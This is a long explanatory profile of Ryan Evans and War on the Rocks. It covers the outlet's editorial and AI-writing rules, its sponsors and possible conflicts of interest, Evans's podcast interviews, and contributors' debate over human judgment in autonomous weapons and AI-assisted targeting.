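# Ryan Evans and War on the Rocks on military AI and defense strategy

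## Who Ryan Evans is and how War on the Rocks chooses what to publish

Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks in 2013 and still runs it. The Washington-based website and its podcasts cover strategy, defense and foreign affairs. War on the Rocks publishes commentary rather than news reporting, mostly from outside contributors such as military officers, veterans, officials, scholars and, increasingly, people who build or finance weapons and software. Many of them write about military AI, and they often disagree with one another. Each article gives its author's views, and the editors' decision to publish it doesn't show whether Evans agrees.

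### Evans's career

Evans took a master's degree in war studies at King's College London. According to CNAS's *Ryan Evans*, a 2014 biography from a Washington think tank, he then held research posts at a London center that studies radicalization and at the Center for National Policy in Washington. In 2010 and 2011 he spent nine months in Helmand Province, Afghanistan, as a civilian social scientist on a Human Terrain Team, a small group the US Army sent to explain local society to its combat units. His own short biography, War on the Rocks' *Ryan Evans*, describes a "deployed U.S. Army civilian", although InfluenceWatch, which profiles media and advocacy groups, calls him an Army veteran. He later criticized the program. FPRI's *Ryan Evans*, his author page at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, lists a 2015 piece on its "seven deadly sins", subtitled as an insider's perspective.

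War on the Rocks began as a two-episode podcast at the Center for National Policy, Evans told his managing editor in *5 Questions with Ryan Evans on WOTR, Afghanistan, and Local Watering Holes* (Amble, 2014). He explained his reasons most fully in a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion interview with Tobin Harshaw, *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*. Evans had come back from Afghanistan disappointed with the tone and quality of the foreign policy debate. He was learning far more from friends and mentors who had served in the military, worked in government or done serious scholarship, and he wanted their voices in the debate. He started the site as a hobby and did not expect it to succeed. In 2017 it began publishing a journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, with the University of Texas. Evans also founded Bedrock, a software company. Bedrock Learning describes it as a spin-off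 from War on the Rocks that offers courses and wargaming to soldiers and to professionals in technology and finance.

### Some terms

Contributors constantly use a few terms. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes targets and plans, but leaves the decision to a person. Acquisition is how the Pentagon, the US defense department, decides what to buy, pays for it and puts it into service. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

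The line between a weapon and the software that advises its user is less clear than in these definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the US military's working definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the thing that strikes the target, and should also cover the software that picks targets and directs force.

### From pitch to publication

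Authors pitch an article in 200 words or fewer through a web form, and writing to Evans directly does not help. War on the Rocks' *Writer portal* lets them choose between the main site, which takes strategy, defense policy and military operations, and Cogs of War, a section opened in June 2025 that takes defense technology, industry and finance. Editors promise a first response within three days. Authors must pitch for themselves unless they are senior military or political leaders, and the outlet refuses anything from a public relations firm.

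A pitch to War on the Rocks needs an argument and a reason why this particular person should make it. The August 2026 version of its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* requires authors to have personal experience of their subject. Editors most readily recognize military service, a government career or a record of peer-reviewed publication. Long work on the ground for an aid group or as a journalist can also count, especially in a war zone. Students and PhD candidates no longer qualify unless they have relevant experience outside the university. The technology desk is open to a wider range of contributors, and its *Contribute to Cogs of War* invites company leaders, engineers and investors alongside officials, servicemembers and analysts.

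If the editors like the pitch, they ask for a draft of 800 to 2,500 words for the main site or 1,500 to 2,000 for Cogs of War. They try to find a reviewer who knows the subject, and they may still drop the piece after working on it. They want the thesis near the top, links for factual claims and almost no acronyms. They also want a recommendation: "Don't just describe, prescribe." Authors must name who should act, such as the Army or the Department of Defense, rather than write that "we" should do something. This pushes writers on military AI away from general worry or enthusiasm and toward proposals that some office could carry out.

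War on the Rocks requires a rebuttal to answer the original article and also make sense to someone who never read it. It should have its own opening and as little "so-and-so says X, but I say Y" as possible. This makes rebuttals better to read, but it can also scatter a long-running dispute over several free-standing articles, and a newcomer who finds one may not notice how much of it answers another.

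War on the Rocks rejects about 95% of submissions. The outlet attributes most rejections to people not following its guidelines, and it turns away at least two articles every day because their authors used AI to write them. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the published arguments are, or of the odds facing a qualified author with a sound draft.

Before these rules took their present form, an Air Force officer who wanted to criticize the service's promotions and leadership asked Evans for permission to write under the name Ned Stark. Evans knew who the officer was. He told Harshaw that he had been skeptical, since the site had used pseudonyms only three times, and that he did some research and asked friends in the military whether the author met the standard. The article became the site's most read in a very long time, and the Air Force chief of staff, General David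 Goldfein, replied in writing and on the podcast. The case shows that the experience test does not keep out people who are angry at their own institution, though the vetting in this instance depended a good deal on whom Evans knew.

### Two imagined pitches

Suppose an Army captain who has run a drone unit for two years sends in a pitch. The captain argues that the Army should let such units retrain their own target-recognition software in the field. In the captain's unit the software kept mistaking tractors for armored vehicles, and the contractor took eleven weeks to send a fix. (The captain and the tractors are both invented.)

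The draft should pass because its argument fits in one sentence, it tells the Army what to do, and the author saw the problem firsthand. It would more likely go to Cogs of War, since it concerns software and the firms that supply it. A reviewer might still ask who checks a retrained model before a crew relies on it to fire, or whether one unit's experience with tractors applies to the rest of the Army. The captain also has to leave out anything classified and cannot cite leaked documents directly, because War on the Rocks lets authors link only to open news reports or analyses of them.

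Suppose a second-year doctoral student in political science pitches a survey experiment. Two thousand Americans read about an air strike. Half learn that an officer chose the target and half that software did, and the second group supports the strike less. The student concludes that public opinion may limit the use of autonomous weapons.

This pitch would fail even if its finding is true. The author is a student with no other relevant experience, and the pitch contains no recommendation. War on the Rocks also does not want articles based on survey experiments, even from a tenured professor. The student would have about as good a chance as the captain with six earlier years as an Air Force intelligence analyst and a new argument, for example that the Air Force should record every case in which an analyst overrules a targeting recommendation.

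By choosing this way, the outlet gains knowledge that is hard to get from a library. The captain knows how long a fix takes and what crews do in the meantime. Discussions of military AI include too little of that kind of detail because few of the people who write about these systems have had to use one.

The losses are harder to see because they are articles that never appeared. Graduate students do a good deal of the technical research on AI, and the rule on students excludes those with no other experience. The demand for a prescription works against authors who conclude that nobody knows yet whether a system works. People who have spent a career inside an institution may also be readier to argue about how it should do its job than about whether it should do that job, though Ned Stark is an exception. The intended readers come from the same field as the writers. Evans (2017) wrote in *The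 Story of the War on the Rocks Membership and You* that the site wanted "the right eyeballs", meaning people who work in national security or care a lot about it, and dismissed everyone else with "Meh."

### Who pays

In its first years, War on the Rocks got its money mostly from readers and small investors. InfluenceWatch records crowdfunding campaigns, $100,000 of seed investment in 2015 and about 900 paying members in 2017. Evans set the price that year at $4.99 a month or $50 a year, so members brought in about $50,000 annually, enough for only a small newsroom. Foundations paid for particular projects. MacArthur Foundation's *War On The Rocks Media* records a $40,000 grant in 2019 for a podcast series on nuclear history, and Carnegie Corporation's *War on the Rocks Media LLC* records a grant the same year for a nuclear documentary podcast.

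War on the Rocks still sells memberships, which now include extra podcasts and newsletters, and it raises the price every year. In one newsletter, listed as weekly in its *Membership Content Preferences*, an author revisits an old article and tests how well its argument has held up. Few opinion outlets do this regularly.

The site now offers advertising, though in 2019 Harshaw praised it for having no ads and so avoiding conflicts of interest in a field full of powerful government contractors. War on the Rocks' *Advertising* offers companies space in its newsletters and on its main podcast, which it says reaches up to 100,000 listeners an episode. One format replaces ordinary ad copy with a "mini episode", an edited conversation of about two minutes with the sponsor's founder or an executive. War on the Rocks' *Events and Sponsorships* adds dinners, salons and live podcast recordings, and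 says the outlet is increasingly looking into co-branded partnerships with companies.

The biggest known sponsor is Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor that has funded Cogs of War since its launch. War on the Rocks is open about this and names the firm at the top of the section's home page, *Cogs of War*. Other companies sponsor single episodes of the main podcast. The episode notes on Podfriend's *War on the Rocks*, a podcast directory's listing, name Onebrief as a sponsor from March 2025 and Legion from August 2025. Onebrief makes military planning software, and Legion sells AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks) to the armed forces. The May 2026 notes name NODA, whose software coordinates autonomous military systems, according to Verdantix's *Noda AI*.

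The worry about conflicts of interest is easiest to see in the episodes themselves:

| Episode | Subject | Link to a funder |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Rozanski (2025), in *Moving at the Speed of War* | Booz Allen's turn toward building technology | The guest is chief executive of Booz Allen, which funds the show |
| Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Pentagon's Integration Challenge* | Getting AI agents to run on military networks | One of three guests is chief executive of Legion, a sponsor of the main podcast |
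| Cronin, Pippert and Evans (2026), in *Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the World's Most Important VC Firms* | Booz Allen's partnership with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | One of two guests is from Booz Allen |
| Donovan and Evans (2026), in *What Does SOUTHCOM's New Autonomous Warfare Command Herald?* | A new US military command for drones and autonomous systems | NODA sponsored the episode |

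A sponsor's product can match an episode's subject for innocent reasons. Companies like to advertise where their customers are listening, and the head of a firm that sells AI agents knows something about them. Still, the written description of the episode with Legion's chief executive omits that Legion had been a sponsor, though Evans may have mentioned it on air. Podcasts also lack the safeguards that articles have. The editors pick the guests themselves, most episodes of Cogs of War are panels, and War on the Rocks promises guests "no 'gotcha' questions".

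In the launch editorial, *Introducing Cogs of War*, Evans (2025) stated that War on the Rocks "retains ultimate editorial control" and that Booz Allen wants this independence too. Evans also welcomed Booz Allen's expertise in finding neglected topics. These statements are compatible because the editors keep control if a sponsor suggests subjects but never touches a draft. The sponsor's suggestions can still shift what the section is about.

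Neither set of War on the Rocks guidelines requires authors to declare financial conflicts of interest, though Cogs of War invites investors and executives to write about markets in which they have money. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine on foreign policy, expects outside contributors to declare such conflicts before publication. In *The Blob Eats Its Own*, a hostile and partisan attack on War on the Rocks, datarepublican complains that the outlet has no published conflict-of-interest policy. Much else in the essay is insinuation, but this complaint is consistent with the outlet's pages for writers.

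Better evidence could settle how much control the editors keep. The contract with Booz Allen would show whether the firm may propose topics, see drafts or withdraw its money at short notice. A count of articles critical of Booz Allen, or of large contractors in general, in Cogs of War and on the main site before and after June 2025 would show whether the tone changed. Rejected pitches would be even stronger evidence, because this kind of influence mostly works through articles that nobody commissions. None of this is public. Funders visibly get airtime and friendly questions, but no one has produced a case of a funder blocking an article.

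In May 2026, Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer and a scholar, took over from Evans as host of Cogs of War and became the section's executive editor (Evans and Panter, 2026, *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War*). The choice of guests is now largely his. In June, War on the Rocks was hiring for another new section, devoted to military AI, whose brief includes ethics and human responsibility, and the same questions will apply to whoever funds it.

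### Rules on AI-written text

AI-written prose has become the most common reason for rejection, and the outlet's two desks have different rules on using AI. In August 2026, War on the Rocks was "not necessarily opposed" to authors using AI to proofread articles for the main site, but it accepted no other use and specifically barred Grammarly's AI writing assistant. As of October 2026, Cogs of War allowed no use at all, even for correcting grammar or punctuation, light polishing or translation into English, and told authors who write poor English to submit it as it is. War on the Rocks promised a larger policy statement in its main guidelines, but none seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the October rules are the outlet's new position or apply only to Cogs of War. An author writing about military AI would be safer assuming the stricter rules apply, since the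 main site steers articles on defense technology to Cogs of War.

Other outlets in the field have different policies on AI use. Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines* rule out articles written mainly by AI, but let authors use it responsibly for research and drafting without having to disclose it.

To enforce its rules, War on the Rocks runs every submission through a detection tool it built, and for Cogs of War it checks hard cases with Pangram, a commercial detector. World History Encyclopedia, which also uses Pangram, acknowledges that detectors can give false positives, and its editors contact an author when the tool flags a text. War on the Rocks does not explain how an author might contest a result. A ban on AI grammar correction is also nearly impossible to enforce this way, because a detector analyzes the finished text and can't show whether a person or an AI made a small correction.

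The ban on translation may do more harm. Ukrainian drone crews have some of the world's most useful experience in the subjects Cogs of War covers, but many of them do not write English. They can send rough English or find a human translator.

The outlet is less strict about AI-generated images. Three of the four episode pages in the table above credit their image to Midjourney, an AI image generator. The exception is the page for the episode about the new command.

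## What Evans has said about military technology

Evans talks about military technology far more than he writes about it. His author page at War on the Rocks lists ten podcasts in a row from late June to late August 2025. His fullest written statement is the June 2025 editorial that launched Cogs of War, though it also announces a new product and its sponsor.

### The comparison with 1940

Evans opens with a 1940 radio address by Franklin Roosevelt, given when the United States was preparing for a war it had not yet joined. Roosevelt said that the government made few weapons itself and would rely on private industry, which had to speed up. Industry would not do this unaided, he explained, because a company might build a plant and find a year or two later that the world had changed and the orders had stopped. The government would therefore advance the money.

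Evans argues that American security now depends on defense technology and that adversaries are advancing rapidly, while the United States has responded "only lethargically, and history punishes the slow." He thinks the country deserves better from industry, investors, politicians and civil servants. He wants the military to adopt new technology throughout defense, with more resources, and to modernize its older systems. He also thinks the public discussion has too many newsletter roundups and LinkedIn-style posts and too few hard questions, which he wants Cogs of War to remedy.

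The editorial offers little evidence that the United States is slow, though a launch notice doesn't need to cite sources. Evans doesn't name an adversary, a late program or a weapon that the country lacks, so readers who doubt the claim have no reason to change their minds. He never mentions AI either. The closest he comes is in the last line, which lists "lines of code" among today's cogs, along with advanced materials and quantum sensors.

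The comparison works well for manufactured goods. A firm that makes attack drones or cheap missiles still has few customers, and the biggest may change its plans with the next budget. Evans discussed this risk with the investor Sherman Williams in October 2025, according to the episode descriptions from War on the Rocks. In February 2026 he interviewed Representative Pat Harrigan about SkyFoundry, a planned government-run facility that could make a million small drones a year. SkyFoundry would give the government a larger role than it has in the passage Evans quotes from Roosevelt, in which the state pays and private companies manufacture.

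With software, the slow parts are getting a program to run on military networks and determining whether it should be trusted there. A bigger factory doesn't help, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Companies that train large AI models have plenty of civilian customers and don't need the Pentagon to pay for their first plant. Evans and Williams also talked about the dangers of easy capital, which is nearly the opposite of Roosevelt's problem.

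Haste is also riskier with software. Suppose SkyFoundry loads its million drones with the same recognition program, which mistakes a civilian truck for a military one once in every 200 looks (an invented rate). If each drone looks at one civilian truck, the program makes about 5,000 mistakes. A software fault goes out with every copy, whereas a bad weld usually spoils one batch. A correction can go out to every copy too, if somebody notices the fault. The 1940 comparison is a good argument for building the drones quickly, but it doesn't help anyone decide how long to test the program first.

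### Fewer commitments, faster technology

Six years before the editorial, Harshaw asked Evans for his personal views on national security, and Evans talked about US commitments and allies, not weapons or software. He thought the United States was "nearly hopelessly overcommitted". He blamed Washington, and partly its foreign policy establishment, for being unable to say that the country can't afford something or won't do it. He wanted allies to do more where they have a more direct interest, above all in Asia. He said Japan, Australia and India had a lot of unused military capacity, though he expected India to be harder to draw in than most people thought.

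Evans also complained that Americans think about foreign policy too much in terms of military bases and operations, and admitted that he does too. He wanted a stronger State Department, a tougher line on China and most US troops out of Afghanistan.

Evans gave the African Sahel as one example, saying that leaving counterterrorism there to France had "worked very well". French troops have since left Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers had seized power, so the example now suggests that an ally with a more direct interest in a fight can still lose it.

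Someone can want the United States to limit its military commitments and still want it to adopt new technology quickly. A country that wants its allies to do more should want cheap weapons they can buy or build, such as drones. Evans went to northeastern Europe for a July 2025 episode of Cogs of War and interviewed a Latvian defense official about Latvia's drone industry and the test ranges the country wants to open to allied companies. Better technology might also let a smaller American force meet its remaining commitments.

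In the editorial, Evans asks for new technology "across all facets of defense", modernized older systems and an "unparalleled edge" over rivals, without choosing among them. In 2019 he had called this inability to choose Washington's main failing. Cheap technology may also weaken the restraint he wanted then, because it's harder to refuse a new mission when a drone patrol costs little and puts no pilot at risk.

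He has sometimes been more specific. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast War on the Rocks*, a directory listing, includes an August 2022 episode on Taiwan in which Evans "banged on" about the need to discuss the island's security together with the size of the US Navy, linking a commitment to the forces needed to keep it. He also gives airtime to people who want the United States to do less abroad, such as Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute, who joined strategy debates on the main podcast in July and November 2025. Evans may have changed his mind since 2019, or he may think the editorial was the wrong place for priorities. He doesn't seem to have written anything that connects the two positions.

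### Four interviews

The editorial called for harder questions, and Evans's own interviews are one place to look for them. War on the Rocks has published transcripts of some episodes, but it seems to offer only short descriptions of the four below. These give the topics and some of the questions but not the follow-ups, so Evans may have pushed a guest harder on air than they suggest.

The most pointed questions were about Nvidia, which wasn't present. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed the company to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, after banning the sales in April. The government would take a 15% fee in return, according to *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology. Carson, Tobin and Evans (2025) discussed the decision that week in *The Chip That Crossed the Line?*. The announced questions included what the reversal revealed about how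 the United States protects its technological edge, whether Nvidia's justifications "hold water", and why normal Americans should care.

Evans had two guests. Brad Carson, a former congressman and defense official, is at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. Liza Tobin, of the advisory firm Garnaut Global, used to work at the CIA and the National Security Council. Tobin's view was already public. She had joined a CNAS podcast a day earlier, and its page, *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025), links to an article she wrote with Matt Pottinger, "Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI".

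Nobody from Nvidia or the administration took part in Evans's discussion. Nvidia's strongest argument is that foreign developers, including Chinese ones, will stay tied to CUDA, its programming platform, if they keep using its chips. A speaker in a later ChinaTalk episode described that argument and called it far-fetched. It may be far-fetched, but a defender of the sales could have made Tobin and Carson answer it. The ChinaTalk episode was about Trump's decision to let China buy the H200, a more powerful chip, which was another policy win for supporters of the sales.

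General Frank Donovan, by contrast, was explaining his own project. He had been on the podcast at least twice before, in 2022 as the Marine commander of an experimental task force in Europe and in 2025 as vice commander of Special Operations Command. By May 2026 he led Southern Command, which handles US military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. He had created its Autonomous Warfare Command on April 21, according to CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean*. The new command is meant to disrupt drug cartels and help after natural disasters. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026) said it would use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms".

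In Donovan and Evans, Donovan mainly argued that drones should move beyond tactical experiments and serve a strategic purpose, such as breaking up cartel networks that Washington has designated as terrorist organizations. He also wanted them to give his command new ways to "see, decide, and act". The description leaves out who would decide, whether any of these systems may pick a target by itself, and the legal basis for using force against cartels. Evans knew that the legal basis was contested, because in October 2025 he had interviewed Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, about US strikes on drug boats. Podfriend lists that episode with the remark that Himes "is concerned".

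No lawyer, Latin American official or critic of the strikes joined Donovan. A serving general might not have agreed to such a panel, and would probably have said little about current operations. Still, Defense One's *Q&A with SOUTHCOM commander Gen. Frank Donovan* (2026), from the same month, raised one harder fact in its first question, a "nearly unimaginable" request for $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office he used to run. The only remark by Evans on his own episode's page is a slip that War on the Rocks corrected. He had said drone "gauntlet", the name of a Pentagon event, when he meant the National Drone Association's "crucible".

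The interview with Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of Booz Allen, was friendlier still. Booz Allen pays for Cogs of War, and the episode description opens with what could be the company's sales pitch: the next war will be won by whoever turns new technology into usable capability "at speed and scale", rather than by the side with the biggest budget or army. Rozanski described turning Booz Allen into a company of builders, the technologies it was betting on, and his path from immigrant and intern to chief executive. War on the Rocks put the episode on its main podcast the next day.

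The pitch was worth challenging. Evans had asked for a better-resourced military two months earlier, so budgets presumably matter. In October 2025 he hosted three missile makers for an episode on why America lacks the stockpiles for a long fight, which is a problem of size as much as speed. Rozanski meanwhile took a similar message to the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that later became Booz Allen's partner, in *Why Speed, Not Size, Will Define the Next War* (Rozanski, Steele and Torenberg, 2025).

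Evans covered that partnership in April 2026 with one guest from each firm, Bryce Pippert of Booz Allen and Matt Cronin of Andreessen Horowitz. Cronin and colleagues discussed, among other topics, how the partnership was supposed to work in practice and why it is still so hard to get technology into government hands. Both are sensible questions, but both guests had a stake in the answers. A founder whose company Andreessen Horowitz had not backed could have described how the deal looked from outside. A Pentagon buyer might have explained what the partnership offers that the department couldn't get by calling a start-up directly.

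### When Evans argues back

These guests were typical of Cogs of War. Of the 17 episodes that Evans hosted before handing the show to Jonathan Panter, 11 had guests from companies or investment firms. Four had officials, government advisers or a member of Congress, one had think-tank authors and one had university researchers. Booz Allen employees appeared in three of the 17. The guest list is reasonable for a show about the defense industry, but it falls short of the "far broader" debate that Evans promised in the editorial. No episode description mentions a guest from a human rights or arms-control group.

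Evans's questions on the show tend to be short and practical, at least in the machine-generated excerpts from War on the Rocks episodes on Rephonic, a podcast database. He asked the Latvian official why American companies should consider doing business in Latvia, which invited the official to advertise the country. He also asked how Latvia would get companies across the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a production contract. That question would help a listener who has to run a program.

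In a March 2026 episode with leaders of three counter-drone companies, Evans delivered what the episode description calls a "rant" about firms that exaggerate their value to Ukraine. In April, he returned to Western firms' troubles there in a conversation with the analyst Michael Kofman.

The best example of the debate he says he wants came years earlier and was not about the defense industry. In early 2020 Evans wrote on Twitter that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe, didn't add much. He then set up a debate, listed in the War on the Rocks feed, with two speakers on each side. Two of the four sat on the science and security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which runs the clock. The description called Evans "an admittedly biased moderator", so listeners knew his view, and the people he disagreed with were there to answer. An episode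 on the Booz Allen partnership could have used the same format.

### AI, and what Evans hasn't said

Evans was interviewing people about AI well before Cogs of War. CNAS's *Horns of a Dilemma Podcast* (2018) lists a conversation in which he asked the political scientist Michael Horowitz whether AI would change the balance of military power. In August 2019 he interviewed Chris Brose of Anduril, a company that makes drones and other autonomous systems, mostly about the Marine Corps' plans. Brose ended by discussing "ethics and autonomy", among other topics. He returned in 2020 and 2023, and the description of the 2023 episode called him and the other guest "old friends" of Evans.

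War on the Rocks was also a forum for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI. *Doors of Perception* (Brady and Perkins, 2019) answered a call for ideas from the commission's co-chairs, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The co-chairs came on the podcast after the commission finished its report (Schmidt, Work and Evans, 2021, *Oh My, AI*). The only question spelled out in the episode's description is a joke about when Evans could replace his editors with an algorithm.

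According to CastFox, Panter's first full episode as host of Cogs of War, in May 2026, covered whether it is too late to stop criminals and hostile states from using AI for cyberattacks or to design new pathogens, and whether the government should get early access to new language models. The descriptions of Evans's episodes of the show don't mention this subject. Evans still hosts the main podcast. Its newer episodes, listed beside the one with Donovan and Evans, cover China's thinking about Taiwan, Ukraine's drone strikes and a team of Marines who built a training program for FPV drones, which pilots fly using an onboard camera. Booz Allen sponsored the Ukraine episode, so its money now goes to the main podcast too.

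Evans does not appear to have published a position on autonomous weapons, or on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. His call for faster adoption doesn't settle either question, since someone could want the Pentagon to buy software faster and still want a person to approve every strike. His choice of guests doesn't show what he thinks either, since they include both Brose, whose company sells autonomous systems, and Mary Wareham, who debated landmines on the podcast in 2020 and came from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

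## The debate over human control, from drones to nuclear weapons

Contributors to War on the Rocks have said much more about autonomous weapons than Evans has. Their disagreements often concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that officials and experts keep citing a requirement that the directive doesn't contain. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, so he is defending his own work, but he also knows what its drafters meant.

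### What the Pentagon requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, which Horowitz takes to mean that an accountable person makes an informed decision beforehand. It does not require a "human in the loop", usually understood as a person who approves each attack, and its drafters left that phrase out on purpose. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't restrict research or prototypes. Developers have to show that a weapon works as intended and that troops can use it lawfully. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. Non-lethal systems and weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from those reviews.

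His clearest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic and it picks its own targets. Nobody approves each burst, but a commander has authorized the gun's use and an operator has decided when to switch it to automatic. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

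Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to search for its target after launch. Jamming has cut all communication, so nobody can overrule the missile. He still counts the commander's authorization and the pilot's launch as human judgment, as they would be with today's radar-guided missiles.

This leaves open how early and how generally someone can decide and still have exercised judgment over a particular death. The word "appropriate" doesn't settle the question, because it leaves the Pentagon to decide how much supervision is enough. That flexibility is sensible when it allows the Pentagon to demand closer supervision of a robot tank than of a missile aimed at bombers. The categories are also flexible. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.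 A change in doctrine could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to the weapon itself.

Arms-control campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead. In September 2025, 42 states backed that phrase in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz explains that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones.

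That objection holds if control means being able to intervene until impact, but it is weaker if control means knowing the weapon, the place and the likely targets well enough to predict what will happen. British doctrine, as The Cove quotes it, seeks meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which nearly combines the two vocabularies. But the disagreement is also substantive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Delegations were again sharply divided at the UN talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

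On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and it's unclear whether the Pentagon met it. CSIS calls this schedule the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though Horowitz mentions that Pentagon directives already come up for review every ten years. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite cut testing short or left commanders less room for judgment. The Pentagon has another reason to hurry. It wants a new four-star headquarters for drones, separate from Southern Command's, to start operating by October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

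Congress may settle part of this. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define what that requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it off, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. Read literally, this would rule out Horowitz's missile, since nobody can stop it after launch. The committee surely didn't mean to outlaw every weapon that can't be recalled, so the definitions in any final law will matter a lot. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the bill would get through Congress, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

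### A lawful strike can still be a mistake

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, worries about software that advises people rather than weapons that act alone. His example is the Maven Smart System, which helped produce and rank targets in the war with Iran. A person still approves the strike, so such a system has the human in the loop that Horowitz says the directive never required. Summers doubts that this person can do the job at the speed the software makes possible.

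Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an officer has to review 300 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift. Without breaks, the officer would have two minutes for each. That could be enough time to check that the coordinates match the photograph, but not to work out why the software chose the building and what a strike would do to the town around it.

Dan Summers borrows a distinction from British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike "could" comply with international law and a policy adviser considers whether "we should" carry it out. A lawful strike may still split a coalition, or turn a community against the troops who depend on it for intelligence, and no fixed rule covers these cases. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before the software is fully integrated, on which judgments must stay with people. He also wants them to use the same technology to improve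 oversight.

A supporter of faster targeting could reply that delay kills people too, and that an enemy with fewer scruples will force others to match its speed. Summers accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, which is why he wants to redesign it. His larger claim, that moral legitimacy has been a main source of Western strength for eighty years, is harder to test, and Western governments have often damaged their legitimacy without AI. The narrower point about time is stronger. If the software is valuable because it allows more strikes per hour, and review takes as long as before, militaries have to hire more reviewers, review less, or give up some of the speed.

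Horowitz and Summers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither thinks that having a person at the controls guarantees good judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise asks whether the people who work with military AI can judge its output well enough. The two writers do disagree about deciding on targets in advance. A commander can decide before takeoff that enemy bombers over the sea are fair targets, since little is likely to happen in the next hour to change that. But whether to hit a compound in a crowded district depends on who is there and on what was agreed with the neighbors that morning, so a commander can't decide it ahead of time. Horowitz similarly concedes that autonomy is easier to imagine on "cleaner" battlefields.

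### When the aircraft surprises its pilot

Both writers assume that the person in charge roughly knows what the machine will do. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes what happens when that person doesn't. Greg Search flight-tested collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside piloted fighters. He writes that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler.

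An older drone that loses contact follows a fixed list of actions, and a test pilot who sees anything else assumes a fault and stops the test. The software in these newer aircraft may instead find a good move that nobody wrote down. Search calls this behavior correct and unexpected, and says no current guidance shows operators how to tell it from a malfunction. He proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft with the same software. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software rather than for a person, state the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

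For example, with invented figures, suppose an autonomous wingman suddenly breaks formation and turns across the pilot's path. In tests, nine out of ten such turns were responses to a real threat and one was a fault. A faulty turn ends in a collision one time in 20, so leaving the wingman alone carries a 0.5% risk. Calling it back during a real threat exposes the pilot to a missile that kills one time in 50, so a recall carries a 1.8% risk, and the pilot should leave the wingman alone. On a training flight there is no missile threat, so the pilot should call it back at once.

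A pilot can't do this calculation in the cockpit, so someone has to do it beforehand and turn it into a rule the pilot has practiced. The figures would come from test flights, and a real enemy will try to provoke the behavior the tests missed. Search wants warfighters to define what makes these aircraft valuable and thinks Directive 3000.09 is the wrong place for such detail. He may be right, but the directive's phrase about judgment means little for this aircraft until someone writes the manual. As Horowitz says, the commander who authorized the flight remains responsible for a turn that surprised even a test pilot.

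### Ukraine and the pull toward autonomy

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy has come largely from jamming, which can break the radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot at any point before impact. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on counts that Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept during six months with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025.

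| What happened | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit, but the warhead failed | about 10% |
| Another drone interfered with the signal | at least 3% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | about 3% |

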